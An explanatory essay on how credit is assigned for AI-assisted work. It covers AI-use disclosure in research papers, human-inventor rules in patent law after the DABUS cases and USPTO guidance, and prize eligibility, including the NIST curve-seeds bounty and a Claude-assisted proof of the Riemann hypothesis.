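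Statements about AI use can also be true but give readers very little information. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, read the AI-use sections of 160 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. One team wrote that AI helped to "assist with writing this paper", which could mean correcting the grammar or doing a good part of the research. Most authors wrote that AI had "assisted" or "helped", and Leysen and colleagues point out that this wording fits any share of the work.

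Mirończuk adds that even a complete statement would not show whether the authors understood what the system gave them. Ines could report the overnight proof with perfect accuracy, including the prompt, and still be unable to defend it.

### How many authors comply

He and Bu's study is the largest on this question. They estimated how much AI-generated text the abstracts of 5.2 million papers contained, using a statistical method that works on groups of papers rather than single ones. AI text increased sharply from 2023, about as fast in journals with AI policies as in those without. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI for writing help, and found 76, or about 0.1%.

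The share of papers disclosing AI use rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later, but even then He and Bu's estimate of AI content was about forty times as high. About two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals that had a policy. He and Bu suggest that the policies may be encouraging some authors to disclose, but roughly 70% of the journals had policies, so two-thirds is close to what one would expect if the policies made no difference.

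The ratio of forty to one does not mean that forty authors broke the rules for each one who followed them. He and Bu's method can't distinguish polished grammar from text that a model wrote from scratch, and some journals exempt polishing. It may also flag formulaic writing, or the English of non-native speakers, as AI text. He and Bu looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements, and many of the policies were too new to affect papers already on their way to publication. Even so, the gap is so large that a great many authors must have used AI without disclosing it.

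Machine-learning researchers disclose AI use far more often. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found statements in 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and in 40% of papers at EMNLP, a language-processing conference that uses a checklist. Neither venue strictly enforced its policy. However, 95 of the ICLR submissions contained the same thorough statement, word for word, that the model had only improved the language and had no part in the science. This may have been true of some of the papers, but the researchers clearly didn't each write the statement to describe their own work.

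Of the 160 submissions from 2027 that Leysen and colleagues read, none reported using no AI, and 24 reported that AI had done research work, such as running experiments, largely on its own. Making the section compulsory probably explains some of the difference from earlier submissions, though researchers were also using AI more by then.

### What disclosure costs

One likely reason for staying silent is that people think less of those who disclose. In all thirteen experiments in Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025), people trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who did not. The experiments covered a range of roles, including professors, analysts, job applicants and investment funds. More than 5,000 people took part, according to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they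 learned the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%.

Schilke and Reimann attribute the drop in trust to a lack of legitimacy, meaning that people see using AI as not quite the proper way to do the job. Gentler wording did not remove the penalty, even when the user said that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed it. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People who liked technology and thought AI was accurate still lost trust, but less of it. Trust fell most when someone else revealed the AI use.

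These experiments were not about scientific papers, and the evidence closer to science is mixed. Mirończuk describes a study by Niszczota and Conway in which 402 members of the American public trusted a researcher less for delegating part of a project to a language model than for delegating it to a PhD student. But Leysen and colleagues cite a study in which machine-learning experts read abstracts written by people, written by a model, or edited by a model. Experts who knew which was which rated all three kinds higher than experts who had to guess. Zhu et al. (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, review earlier work suggesting that AI use may lower readers' opinion of the author more than their opinion of the text. In one study, readers trusted the writing about as much as before but thought its author was less qualified and had made less effort.

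Leysen and colleagues ran the most direct test, but they used AI reviewers, as some conferences have begun to do. They took 150 ICLR 2027 submissions and changed only the body of the AI-use section. Six AI models then produced 23,652 reviews of the different versions. The table compares the results with how often real authors reported each kind of use. It leaves out one paper that used AI only as part of its method.

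| What the statement reported | Real papers | Effect on the rating, compared with "no AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Writing help | 61 | Not significant |
| Help with code | 37 | Not significant (four reviewers tested) |
| Help with the research, such as analysis | 37 | Not significant (four reviewers tested) |
| An agent planned and ran the experiments | 24 | Significantly lower for three of six reviewers |
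| AI did everything | 0 | Lower on average for all six |

To estimate the effect on acceptance, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference at which one AI reviewer decides and only one accepted paper switches to the agent statement. For the reviewers with a significant penalty, the share of accepted papers that were then rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher with the switch than with a second review alone. The effect may be smaller at real conferences, which use several reviewers, and the agent statement was also blunter than what most authors write. For most journals, the important question is whether an AI-use statement by itself changes a human reviewer's rating, and Leysen and colleagues know of no study that has tested this.

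### Why the rule is hard to enforce

Suppose an author thinks only about their own interests. Disclosing AI use is certain to hurt them, while staying silent would hurt them more, but only if somebody finds out. If exposure would be three times as bad as disclosure, silence is the better choice unless the chance of getting caught is above one in three. For most papers the chance is surely much lower. Many researchers disclose because they think it is right, but a rule that relies on them puts them at a disadvantage against those who stay silent.

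Journals have no good way to raise the chance of detection. He and Bu's method gives an estimate for a large group of papers and can't show that a particular author used AI. Mirończuk notes that detectors for single papers may wrongly flag people whose first language is not English, and that fear of these detectors may lead researchers to write blander prose. arXiv avoids these problems by acting only on blatant evidence, but this catches only careless authors. Someone who has a model write the entire paper and then fixes the references will probably avoid detection. The research-integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) supported arXiv's ban but warned that it may be impossible to police at scale.

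A compulsory disclosure section forces authors to say something about their use of AI, but they can still understate what it did. If human reviewers react at all like the AI reviewers, authors will be most tempted to report an agent's work as writing help, because admitting to writing help doesn't hurt a paper's chances, while admitting to an agent may get it rejected. Nobody outside the research group can easily check which kind of help the authors had.

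Part of the publishers' answer is that authors are responsible whether or not they used AI. Under COPE's statement, which Oklahoma State University quotes for its researchers, authors are liable for any breach of publication ethics, even in parts that an AI tool produced. A journal can therefore act on an invented reference or a false result without first proving that AI was involved. This works well for errors, but it doesn't help a reader tell whether a correct result shows that its author is a good mathematician.

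Publishers also say that disclosing AI use is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing* quotes one influential publisher as welcoming "the thoughtful use of AI tools". That publisher lets each editor decide whether a particular use was appropriate, and neither COPE nor ICMJE explains how disclosed use should affect the evaluation of a paper. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* (2026) argues that this uncertainty makes disclosure risky. Reviewers know roughly how to treat a competing-interests statement, but they have no shared understanding of what an AI statement means, so some may read it as a sign of laziness and others may ignore it.

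Glynn has less sympathy for authors who keep quiet. When He and Bu described their hesitation as a "cautious approach", Glynn responded, "I would describe it as a lie", and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. That seems right morally, since an author who signs a false statement deceives the reader, whatever the consequences of honesty would have been. But hidden AI use seems harder to police than hidden payments. A drug company's payment to a researcher leaves records with the company and the bank, and a journalist can sometimes find them years later. The record of what an author asked a language model is usually in the author's own account.

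## Who is the inventor when an AI produced the invention?

Courts in the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia and Japan now all require a human inventor. A company can use AI to find a new drug, but it has to name a person on the patent application. If no person did enough to count as an inventor, the company probably can't get a valid patent. Mistakes are also more serious than on a paper, because a journal can correct a byline but a patent that names the wrong inventors may be worthless.

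### The DABUS cases

Most of the rulings come from test cases that Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, brought around the world. From 2018 he applied for patents on a food container and a flashing light, naming his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of both. Thaler said that he had conceived neither invention, and that he was entitled to the patents because he owned DABUS. The British and American courts accepted his account without testing it, so their rulings are not evidence that DABUS invented anything on its own.

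In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in US patent cases, rejected the applications because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual". The US Supreme Court reads that word as a human being unless Congress has indicated otherwise, and the Act also refers to inventors as "himself or herself", never "itself". Thaler argued that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation and disclosure, but the judges called this speculative and without basis in the statute. They left open whether people can patent inventions they make with AI's help.

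In *Thaler (Appellant) v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks (Respondent)* (2023), the UK Supreme Court also ruled unanimously. It held that an inventor must be a natural person and that owning the machine, DABUS, gave Thaler no right to a patent. Thaler had relied on the doctrine of accession, under which the owner of a cow also owns her calf. The court replied that this doctrine covers physical property, and an invention isn't physical. It did not decide whether the law should protect advances that machines make on their own, which it regarded as a question of policy. It also noted that Thaler had never claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as "a highly sophisticated tool", and that if he had, the outcome "might well have been different".

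The European Patent Office's Legal Board of Appeal had turned Thaler down in December 2021 because an inventor must be someone with legal capacity. As a fallback, Thaler named no inventor and claimed the patent as the machine's owner. The board rejected that too, because under the European Patent Convention the right to a patent starts with the inventor. However, it thought AI-generated inventions might be patentable in principle, in which case an invention could qualify for a patent while nobody was entitled to apply for one. The board also knew of no case law that stopped a machine's user or owner from naming themselves as the inventor.

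Germany's Federal Court of Justice took a more practical approach in June 2024. It ruled out DABUS as inventor but let Thaler name himself, with a note that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. The note has no legal effect, but it lets an applicant disclose the machine's part. In the court's view, a person can be the inventor if they significantly influenced the result, even if AI did much of the work. The judges believed that no existing system searched for inventions without any human preparation or influence. That may still be true, but typing a single sentence into an agent is a very small influence, and the court did not say how much influence is enough.

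Thaler won in court only in Australia, where a Federal Court judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in July 2021. Five judges reversed that decision in April 2022, and the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. According to IPwars' *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (2023), the British judges were willing to take Thaler's statements at face value, unlike the Australian High Court. Australian courts have therefore not settled whether Thaler or another person could have been the inventor on the same facts.

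South Africa granted a patent naming DABUS as the inventor in 2021. Its patent office checks that the forms are in order and doesn't examine the invention, so the grant is weak evidence of what a South African court would decide.

Japan gave the clearest answer. *AI as an Inventor of Patents?* (Yabe, 2025) describes how the Tokyo District Court relied on a statute that treats inventions as products of human creative activity, and on the requirement to state the inventor's "name", which it read as a person's name. The Intellectual Property High Court agreed in January 2025. SOFTIC, a Japanese software-law centre, reported that the High Court held that only inventions made by a natural person qualify for patents. The court also rejected Thaler's argument that he owned the inventions as a landowner owns the fruit of a tree. Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal on 4 March 2026, which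 made the High Court's ruling final.

An invention with no human inventor cannot be patented in Japan. The American and British courts didn't rule as broadly, but their rulings have the same effect, since an application needs an inventor and the inventor has to be human. How much a person must do to count as an inventor remains unsettled.

### How US law identifies an inventor

A patent ends with numbered claims, which define what its owner can stop others from making, using or selling. Inventorship, unlike authorship, depends on who conceived what those claims describe. According to the USPTO, the inventor's idea must include every feature that a claim requires.

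Building or testing the invention is called reduction to practice, and it doesn't normally make anyone an inventor. Unpredictable fields such as chemistry are an exception, because it may be impossible to know that a compound will work until an experiment succeeds. Conception and reduction to practice can then happen at the same moment.

Several people can share an invention without contributing equally or working on every claim. To decide who qualifies, courts use three factors from a 1998 case, *Pannu v. Iolab*. Each joint inventor must:

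- contribute significantly to the conception or reduction to practice of the invention;
- make a contribution that is "not insignificant in quality" when measured against the full invention;
- do more than explain well-known concepts or the current state of the field to the real inventors.

Someone who fails any one of these factors is not a joint inventor. The first factor's mention of reduction to practice refers to the exception for unpredictable fields, so a technician who only carries out another person's idea still doesn't qualify.

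### Two sets of guidance

USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) applied the Pannu factors to a person working alone with an AI system, much as if that person were one member of a team. USPTO acknowledged that an AI system might do things that would make a human an inventor, but the system still couldn't be named as one. Inventorship therefore depended on whether the person's own contribution was significant.

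Under the guidance, someone who only presented a problem to an AI system might not be an inventor, but someone who constructed a prompt to get a particular solution might be. Recognising a good output was not necessarily enough, but improving it significantly could be. Owning or overseeing the system did not count, though designing or training one to solve a specific problem could. An applicant had to cancel or amend any claim to which no person had contributed significantly.

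In November 2025 USPTO rescinded all of this. It reasoned that the Pannu factors are for deciding which of several people are joint inventors. An AI system is not a person, so the factors don't apply when one person works with AI, and the only question is whether that person conceived the invention. USPTO considers AI systems tools, like laboratory equipment, software and research databases, even though they may "provide services and generate ideas".

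To support this, the USPTO cited an 1853 ruling about the telegraph, in which the Supreme Court held that Samuel Morse was still an inventor even though he had got information from books and conversations with scientists. The ruling is a good precedent for a chemist who asks a model how an enzyme works, but a weaker one for a chemist who receives a finished molecule, because Morse put the pieces together himself.

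The new test is stricter on paper but may be easier to pass in practice. In 2024, a person working alone with AI needed to have made a significant contribution to each claim, and now they need to have conceived the whole of each claim. But USPTO had earlier told examiners to weigh any evidence about who contributed what, and had reminded applicants to submit evidence that AI had made a named inventor's supposed contribution. The 2025 notice omits both, and it keeps the general presumption that applicants have named the right people.

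It also doesn't address whether a person can conceive an invention by reading it on a screen. Arguably they can, because after reading the output they have a complete and definite idea in mind, and it came from a tool rather than from another inventor. But courts have held that someone who gets an invention from another person and merely appreciates it has not conceived it, and a judge might well think the same of someone who got it from a machine.

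The Pannu factors apply again when two or more people work on a project. Each person's contribution must then be significant relative to the full invention, and a judge could hardly assess that without noticing how much of the invention came from the AI. Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI’s Contributions in Drug Discovery?* objects that the 2025 guidance ignores differences between AI models and the collaborative way in which people develop drugs.

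### A drug under both versions

Suppose Omar, a chemist at a small company, wants a drug that blocks an enzyme involved in lung scarring. His company hopes to patent the exact molecule. He could find it in four ways:

- The vague prompt: Omar asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks the enzyme. It outputs one structure, a laboratory makes it by standard methods, and it works.
- The specific prompt: Omar has worked out that a certain ring of atoms should fit a groove in the enzyme. He gives the system the ring, shows where a side chain should go, and asks which side chain would bind most tightly.
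- The selection: A vague prompt produces 400 structures. Omar chooses twelve on the basis of his experience, tests them, and finds one that works.
- The altered molecule: The best of the twelve damages liver cells. Omar identifies the part responsible and replaces it with something safer.

Neither version of the guidance gives certain answers, but these seem the most likely ones:

| Route | 2024 guidance | 2025 guidance |
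|---|---|---|
| Vague prompt | Probably no inventor, since Omar posed a problem and recognised the answer | Unclear: he had only a goal before the output, but a complete idea after reading it |
| Specific prompt | Probably Omar, because he designed the prompt to get a particular solution | Probably Omar, with AI as his tool, though he didn't have the side chain in mind beforehand |
| Selection | Possibly Omar, if his experiments were needed to establish what the molecule did | Possibly Omar, but a court may ask whether choosing a structure is conceiving it |
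| Altered molecule | Omar | Omar |

In the case of the specific prompt, the wording of the claims matters. If Omar claims the exact molecule, one feature of it came from the AI. If he claims the whole family of molecules with his ring in that position, he had that idea in mind before he opened the program, but he would have to show how to make and use the family, which could be difficult.

The selection route is common in laboratories. In 2025, Aarti Krishnan and colleagues reported using AI to generate nearly thirty million candidate antibiotics, of which 22 were made and tested. One, called DN1, was potent against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers had set the problem and the criteria but did not know DN1's structure until the software produced it. In *Intellectual property challenges in AI driven drug discovery*, the law firm Sterne Kessler asks whether choosing a compound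 to develop is the inventive contribution in such cases. It considers conception a problem for drug discovery even under the revised guidance.

The altered molecule is the safest case because USPTO once worked through a similar one. *Developing a Therapeutic Compound for Treating Cancer*, an example USPTO wrote for its 2024 guidance, describes software that scores about 20,000 known compounds by how well they should bind to a protein. A professor and a postdoctoral researcher synthesize the six highest-scoring compounds, find that the best one also binds to the healthy form of the protein, and change its structure. USPTO counts these two as inventors, but not the data scientist who trained the software for general use. It also excludes the colleague who entered the data and sorted the results, because that work took only ordinary skill. USPTO has since withdrawn the guidance, but the two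 inventors would probably pass the 2025 test as well because they devised the change themselves.

### What happens if the patent names the wrong person

A patent from the USPTO does not settle who made the invention. In 2024 the USPTO said that its guidance did not have "the force and effect of law". The 2025 notice doesn't repeat that statement, but it too is only guidance for examiners. Judges interpret the statute for themselves, and a company sued for infringement can argue that the patent names the wrong inventors. Omar's patent is therefore most likely to be challenged in this way if his drug makes a lot of money.

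*Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* (2026), a Federal Circuit case about garden railings, shows how serious the result can be. Fortress had two patents on a ready-assembled panel of vertical cables, which named its owner and one employee as the inventors. During a lawsuit against a rival, it emerged that two people at a Chinese partner company, Alfonso Lin and Hua-Ping Huang, had suggested how to stop the cables from twisting. Fortress agreed that they were co-inventors and added Lin to the patents, but it couldn't find Huang, who had left his job in 2016.

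US law lets a patent owner correct the list of inventors, and a corrected patent stays valid. But a court can order the correction only after giving notice and a hearing to everyone concerned, and the judges held that this included Huang. Because Fortress could not notify him, it could not correct the patents, and both were invalid in their entirety. The judges rejected Fortress's argument that naming one true inventor should be enough, and held that a patent is invalid if it lists its inventors incorrectly and the law provides no way to correct it.

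In its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026), filed in May, Fortress Iron said that it had since found Huang and had asked USPTO to add him. It also warned that the ruling gave every co-inventor a "kill switch", because a former employee now working for a competitor could invalidate the patent by objecting to being named.

The missing inventor in *Fortress* was human, so the ruling doesn't directly decide anything about AI. The risk it poses to AI-assisted patents depends on what the person did. If Omar and the AI system each supplied part of the idea, leaving the system off the patent is probably not the same mistake as leaving off Huang, because the statute requires the names of all the individuals who invented something, and a machine is not an individual. A challenger would have to argue that Omar's own conception was incomplete.

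The danger is greater if the system supplied everything. Omar would then be wrongly named as an inventor, and Thomson Reuters' *When AI drives discovery* (2026) explains that the correction procedure "cannot supply a human inventor where none exists". The patent would be invalid under the reasoning in *Fortress*. If the company knew where the molecule had come from and named Omar anyway, it might also face a charge of inequitable conduct, which means deceiving the patent office about something that mattered to its decision. A patent obtained through such deception is unenforceable.

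The outcome is less clear for a patent with one claim that Omar conceived and another that came entirely from the machine. In 2024 the USPTO said that inventorship in such a patent is improper as a whole, but it told examiners to reject only the affected claims. An applicant can drop a bad claim during examination. Once the patent is granted and in litigation, *Fortress* gives a challenger some reason to attack the whole patent.

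### What applicants have reason to do

Careful companies will keep records of what their scientists thought and when. The USPTO says that an inventor who can't describe the invention in detail can't objectively prove later that they had the complete idea. Omar's best evidence would be a dated note describing the ring and the groove, written before he ran the software. Saved prompts would also help him if they were specific, but a record showing only one vague sentence would help his opponent.

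Applicants also have a reason to overstate the human part. An examiner will normally believe them, and an AI system can't come forward to claim the idea as a human colleague might. Thaler said openly that a machine, DABUS, had done the inventing. The British courts ruled against him and suggested that he might have done better by calling DABUS a tool. An applicant with the same facts and less candour could well have received a patent. The threat of a lawsuit discourages overstatement somewhat, but most patents never reach a courtroom, and by the time one does, the company may have benefited from it for years.

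A more honest response is to add human work. Thomson Reuters advises drug companies whose starting molecule came from AI to focus on what people did afterwards, such as selecting, modifying or formulating it. A drug often needs this work anyway. But a company might also alter a good molecule just so that a chemist has something to claim, or patent a particular tablet when the real advance was the compound inside it. These narrower patents are easier for rivals to get around.

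The company could also keep the invention secret instead of patenting it. A trade secret needs no inventor and has no fixed expiry date, but the protection ends once somebody else works it out. Secrecy is therefore a poor choice for a drug, because regulators have to know what is in a pill and competitors can analyse it. It suits a manufacturing process much better, or AI search results showing which thousand molecules failed. But other researchers wouldn't have that knowledge and might spend money repeating the same failures.

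### Should the law change?

Japan's government has gone furthest in reconsidering the rules. Its Intellectual Property Strategic Program of June 2025, which Yabe describes, does not rule out crediting an AI system as an inventor. It explores whether this could depend on the system's ability to set the problem, select solutions and judge how well they work. It also lists people who might be inventors instead, including developers who chose training data and people who wrote prompts or reviewed outputs. The program asked a government subcommittee on patents to reach conclusions. After the Supreme Court's decision in March 2026, SOFTIC said it hoped legislation would settle the matter. Britain's government consulted on similar questions and decided in 2022 to leave patent law unchanged.

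In the United States, some patent lawyers want Congress to let whoever owns an invention apply for a patent without naming any inventor. They would replace "individual" in the statutory definition with "inventive entity" and remove the inventor's oath. Omar's company would no longer have to pretend that he conceived a molecule he had only read about. However, being named on a patent is also a form of credit, and a chemist who devised a drug could lose it if her employer found it simpler to name nobody. Congress would also have to decide who owns an AI system's output. The user, the user's employer, the developer and the owner of the computers could each claim it, and the contracts between them may conflict.

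The main argument for protecting AI-generated inventions is that devising an invention often costs less than developing and testing it. A new drug must go through years of clinical trials, and most candidates fail. Those trials cost the same whether a chemist or a machine proposed the molecule. Without a patent, competitors could wait for the results and then sell copies, so the company might never run the trials, and patients would be worse off. Supporters add that patents make companies publish what they would otherwise hide.

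Opponents can answer that patents restrict what everyone else can do, which is justified only if they lead to inventions that wouldn't otherwise exist. They can add that a machine doesn't need an incentive to invent. In 2024 the USPTO gave this as one of its reasons for focusing on human contributions, saying it did not want to lock up "innovation created without human ingenuity". If an AI system can produce a thousand useful molecules in an afternoon, a company with enough computing power could patent a whole area of chemistry before anyone had tested much of it.

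AI also complicates the test for obviousness. To be patentable, an invention must not be obvious to a person of ordinary skill in the field, and if ordinary chemists all have the same AI system, many of its outputs may be obvious to them. The Tokyo District Court cited the difficulty of defining this person as one of its reasons for leaving the question of AI inventors to the legislature.

The case for protection seems strong for drugs and fairly weak for Thaler's food container, which a manufacturer could test cheaply and start selling within months. Patent law treats the two alike, but other rules could treat them differently. US law already gives a newly approved chemical drug a period of exclusivity, usually five years, that doesn't depend on who invented it. Lengthening that period for drugs without a human inventor would compensate companies for the trials, which are the expensive part,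 without requiring anyone to swear that they invented the molecule.

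## Who can win a prize for a discovery made with AI?

A person who used AI can probably win a prize for the result, but the AI system can't. Prize bodies have more freedom than patent offices because no statute determines whom they reward, but most wrote their rules with human discoverers in mind. The hardest test so far is the million-dollar Millennium Prize for the Riemann hypothesis. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, has not decided how to treat a proof made with AI.

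Some prizes reward an answer the sponsor wants, while others honour a person's achievement or are meant to increase human understanding. A mathematician who proved a famous conjecture by hand usually provided all three, so organisers seldom had to say which one they were rewarding. An AI system can produce the answer without a personal achievement or any gain in human understanding.

### A bounty for an answer

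In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects that much of the internet now uses for encryption and digital signatures. Each curve came from a "seed", an arbitrary-looking number that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied without explanation, which made some people suspicious. In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, in *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, offered $12,288 for the origin of five seeds, or three times as much if the winner gave the money to charity. An NSA employee was rumoured to have made the seeds by hashing English sentences, or scrambling the text into a number of fixed length.

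Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude in October 2026 without mentioning the rumour. Claude found in under half an hour that the NSA had used an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock. The NSA's program drew twenty bytes at a time, tried them as a seed, and threw them away if they didn't give a valid curve.

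Accounts of who solved the problem differ. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, names ten Anthropic employees, while the title of Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) credits the model. The winners gave the tripled prize of $36,864 to the Internet Security Research Group, a nonprofit, whose own account, *A Good Day for Cryptography* (Robinson, 2026), credits "a team of researchers at Anthropic". Nobody had to decide who solved it, because Valsorda wanted the information and could check it by writing the program again himself. He lists Amir Omidi as both a solver and a funder of the prize. This overlap would look bad for most prizes, but here the answer was easy to check and the money went to charity.

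Even so, somebody had to judge what counted as an answer. Valsorda paid the full amount even though he had asked people to crack five hashes, and the hashes turned out not to come from sentences. He also could not work out why the procedure produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis

A smooth formula estimates how many prime numbers there are up to any number x. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error in this estimate is never much larger than the square root of x. The hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line.

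Howlett (2026) reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude made progress on a related problem in August 2026. People contributed little to that result. According to TechSpot, they mostly encouraged the model, such as by telling it to "keep going".

Levent Alpöge did much more for the full proof, which he announced on 20 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account at length. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov devised in the late 1960s for a simpler relative of the hypothesis. Stepanov counted the solutions of an equation by building a function that is zero repeatedly at every solution. Such a function can have only a limited number of zeros, counting repeats, so the more often each one repeats, the fewer solutions there can be. Mathematicians usually detect a repeated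 zero by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers.

Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a setting where he thought they might work again. He and Claude then looked at chains of "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would have the same effect as one extra repeat of a zero. Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, which means a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and he said there were tens of such moments. He wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

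Alpöge's list of the main steps, which Claude compiled, runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, to 16 November. He also warned that where Claude's knowledge of the mathematics exceeded his, he was roughly paraphrasing its summaries. The record of who did what therefore comes from both the AI system and an employee of the company that sells it.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) argued that current AI could not have found the proof alone and that Alpöge directed the process. The first claim is hard to assess without giving the same model the same problem and no human guidance. Alpöge's account supports the second claim more strongly for the early stages than for the end. His case seems to fall between two of Ines's cases, the borrowed idea and the steered search. He chose the strategy and recognised what was promising,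 and Claude supplied at least some of the decisive ideas.

### What the Clay Institute's rules require

The Clay Mathematics Institute's current *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* dates from September 2018. No clause mentions computers, AI, or how a solver found the solution. A solution must meet the conditions in this table before the institute can award a prize.

| Clause | Condition | The Riemann proof in early December 2026 |
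|---|---|---|
| 4a and 6 | Publication in a refereed mathematics outlet of worldwide repute | Not met, since Alpöge has released Lean code and a short statement |
| 4b | At least two years since publication | The two years have not begun |
| 4c and 7 | General acceptance by mathematicians after rigorous examination | Computer checks show that the proof is correct, but mathematicians are still studying how it works |
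| 4d | A satisfactory answer to the official problem | Apparently met, since it proves the hypothesis itself |
| 7 | A favourable decision by the institute, advised by at least three people, two of them experts in the area | Cannot start until the proof meets the other conditions |

Alpöge therefore needs to publish a paper. The institute doesn't accept solutions sent to it directly and won't look at extra material from the author. It can relax its requirements for the journal if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct, and a computer-checked proof should make that advice easy to give. But the two-year wait has no such exception. Even if a journal had published the proof on the day of the announcement, the institute could not have paid before late November 2028.

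If a prize requires a journal paper, the journal's authorship rules also apply. Alpöge could not list Claude as a co-author in most journals, and he would have to answer for the whole argument himself. That will take work, because by his own account he had little mastery of one of the main areas of mathematics involved.

To judge general acceptance, the institute may look at what independent researchers publish about the proof, how much conferences discuss it, and whether it has won other awards. Using other awards as evidence is slightly circular, since another committee could be waiting for Clay's decision. Mathematicians are paying attention to the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk by Thorne.

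The institute must then decide who gets the money. Clause 8a allows it to pay nobody, pay one person, or divide the prize among "multiple solvers of a Problem or their heirs". The most natural result would be a prize for Alpöge alone, not shared with Claude, because clause 8d makes only a "person" eligible.

It is less clear whether a company could be that person. The US Patent Act refers to an inventor as "himself or herself", but Clay's rules refer to any person seeking a prize as "itself". Clause 8d also borrows a definition from US tax law, where a person can be a company. Anthropic might therefore be able to argue that it is eligible, although clause 8a mentions heirs, which suggests that its drafter had human beings in mind. Clause 8d is mainly meant to exclude people with close ties to the institute, such as its board members and major donors, and working for an AI company is not one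 of those ties.

Under clause 8b, the institute pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights published earlier. It can mention the earlier work in the citation or recommend including its author in the award. For the Riemann proof, the obvious candidate is Stepanov's method, and the OpenAI result of 6 October may be another. Claude's ideas do not fall under this clause because they are part of the solution.

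Credit for earlier work was an issue in the only Millennium Prize the institute has awarded. Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, and the institute awarded him the prize more than seven years later, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). Perelman turned it down, partly because he thought Richard Hamilton, who had developed the method he used, deserved as much credit.

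Somebody posting as theHigherGeometer (2026) imagined a bolder use of clause 8b: since OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize, the money could go to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose research programme led to the solution. But the clause refers to "the inclusion of the author of prior work in the award", which sounds like adding somebody to the winners. It would be a stretch to use it to give earlier authors the whole prize because the solver was a machine.

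Under clause 8c, the institute may award no prize if it can't decide whether a solution is correct, who should get credit for it, or whether an award is appropriate. It can then reconsider only if new information comes to light and another two years pass. Claude's large part in the proof doesn't by itself make the attribution uncertain, and Alpöge's saved sessions could help show which ideas came from Claude. But even if everyone agreed on exactly which ideas those were, the institute would still have to decide whether paying Alpöge for them was appropriate, and the sessions wouldn't help with that decision.

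All of this could change, because clause 3a lets the institute modify or interpret the rules as it likes. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and added, "We haven't decided" (Forshaw, 2026, *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*). Outsiders may never learn the reasons for the decision, because the institute gives solvers no explanation and normally keeps its deliberations confidential for fifty years.

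### Does anybody have to understand the proof?

The Clay Mathematics Institute has said more about what it values than about who it will pay. After OpenAI's announcement, the institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the prize process as "deliberately unhurried" and expressed hope for "waves of new human understanding". On 4 December, its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the Riemann announcement a moment of enormous historic significance, but said the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous.

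The word "required" is surprising, because the 2018 rules require rigorous examination and general acceptance but never mention understanding. The Clay Mathematics Institute links acceptance to understanding, saying that its rules rest on correctness and on "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding".

For most of the history of mathematics, experts accepted a major proof because some of them had read it, which usually takes months, as Yates (2026) pointed out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. With Lean, they can accept a proof that nobody has read, but a successful check doesn't show which of the millions of lines contain the important ideas, or whether those ideas would work on other problems. Someone who understands the proof could explain it to a colleague in an hour and say roughly where it would fail if one of the assumptions changed.

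One argument for requiring understanding is that it serves the purpose of the prize. The institute says it chose the problems because solving them would force mathematicians to develop new methods. Most experts already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so confirming it changes their view of the primes less than a good explanation would. Marcus wrote two days after the announcement that nobody had yet drawn general lessons from the proof. If the institute paid immediately, it would give its largest reward before mathematicians had gained much of the benefit. Delaying payment also gives the solver a reason to write a readable account, which is hard work that otherwise brings little credit.

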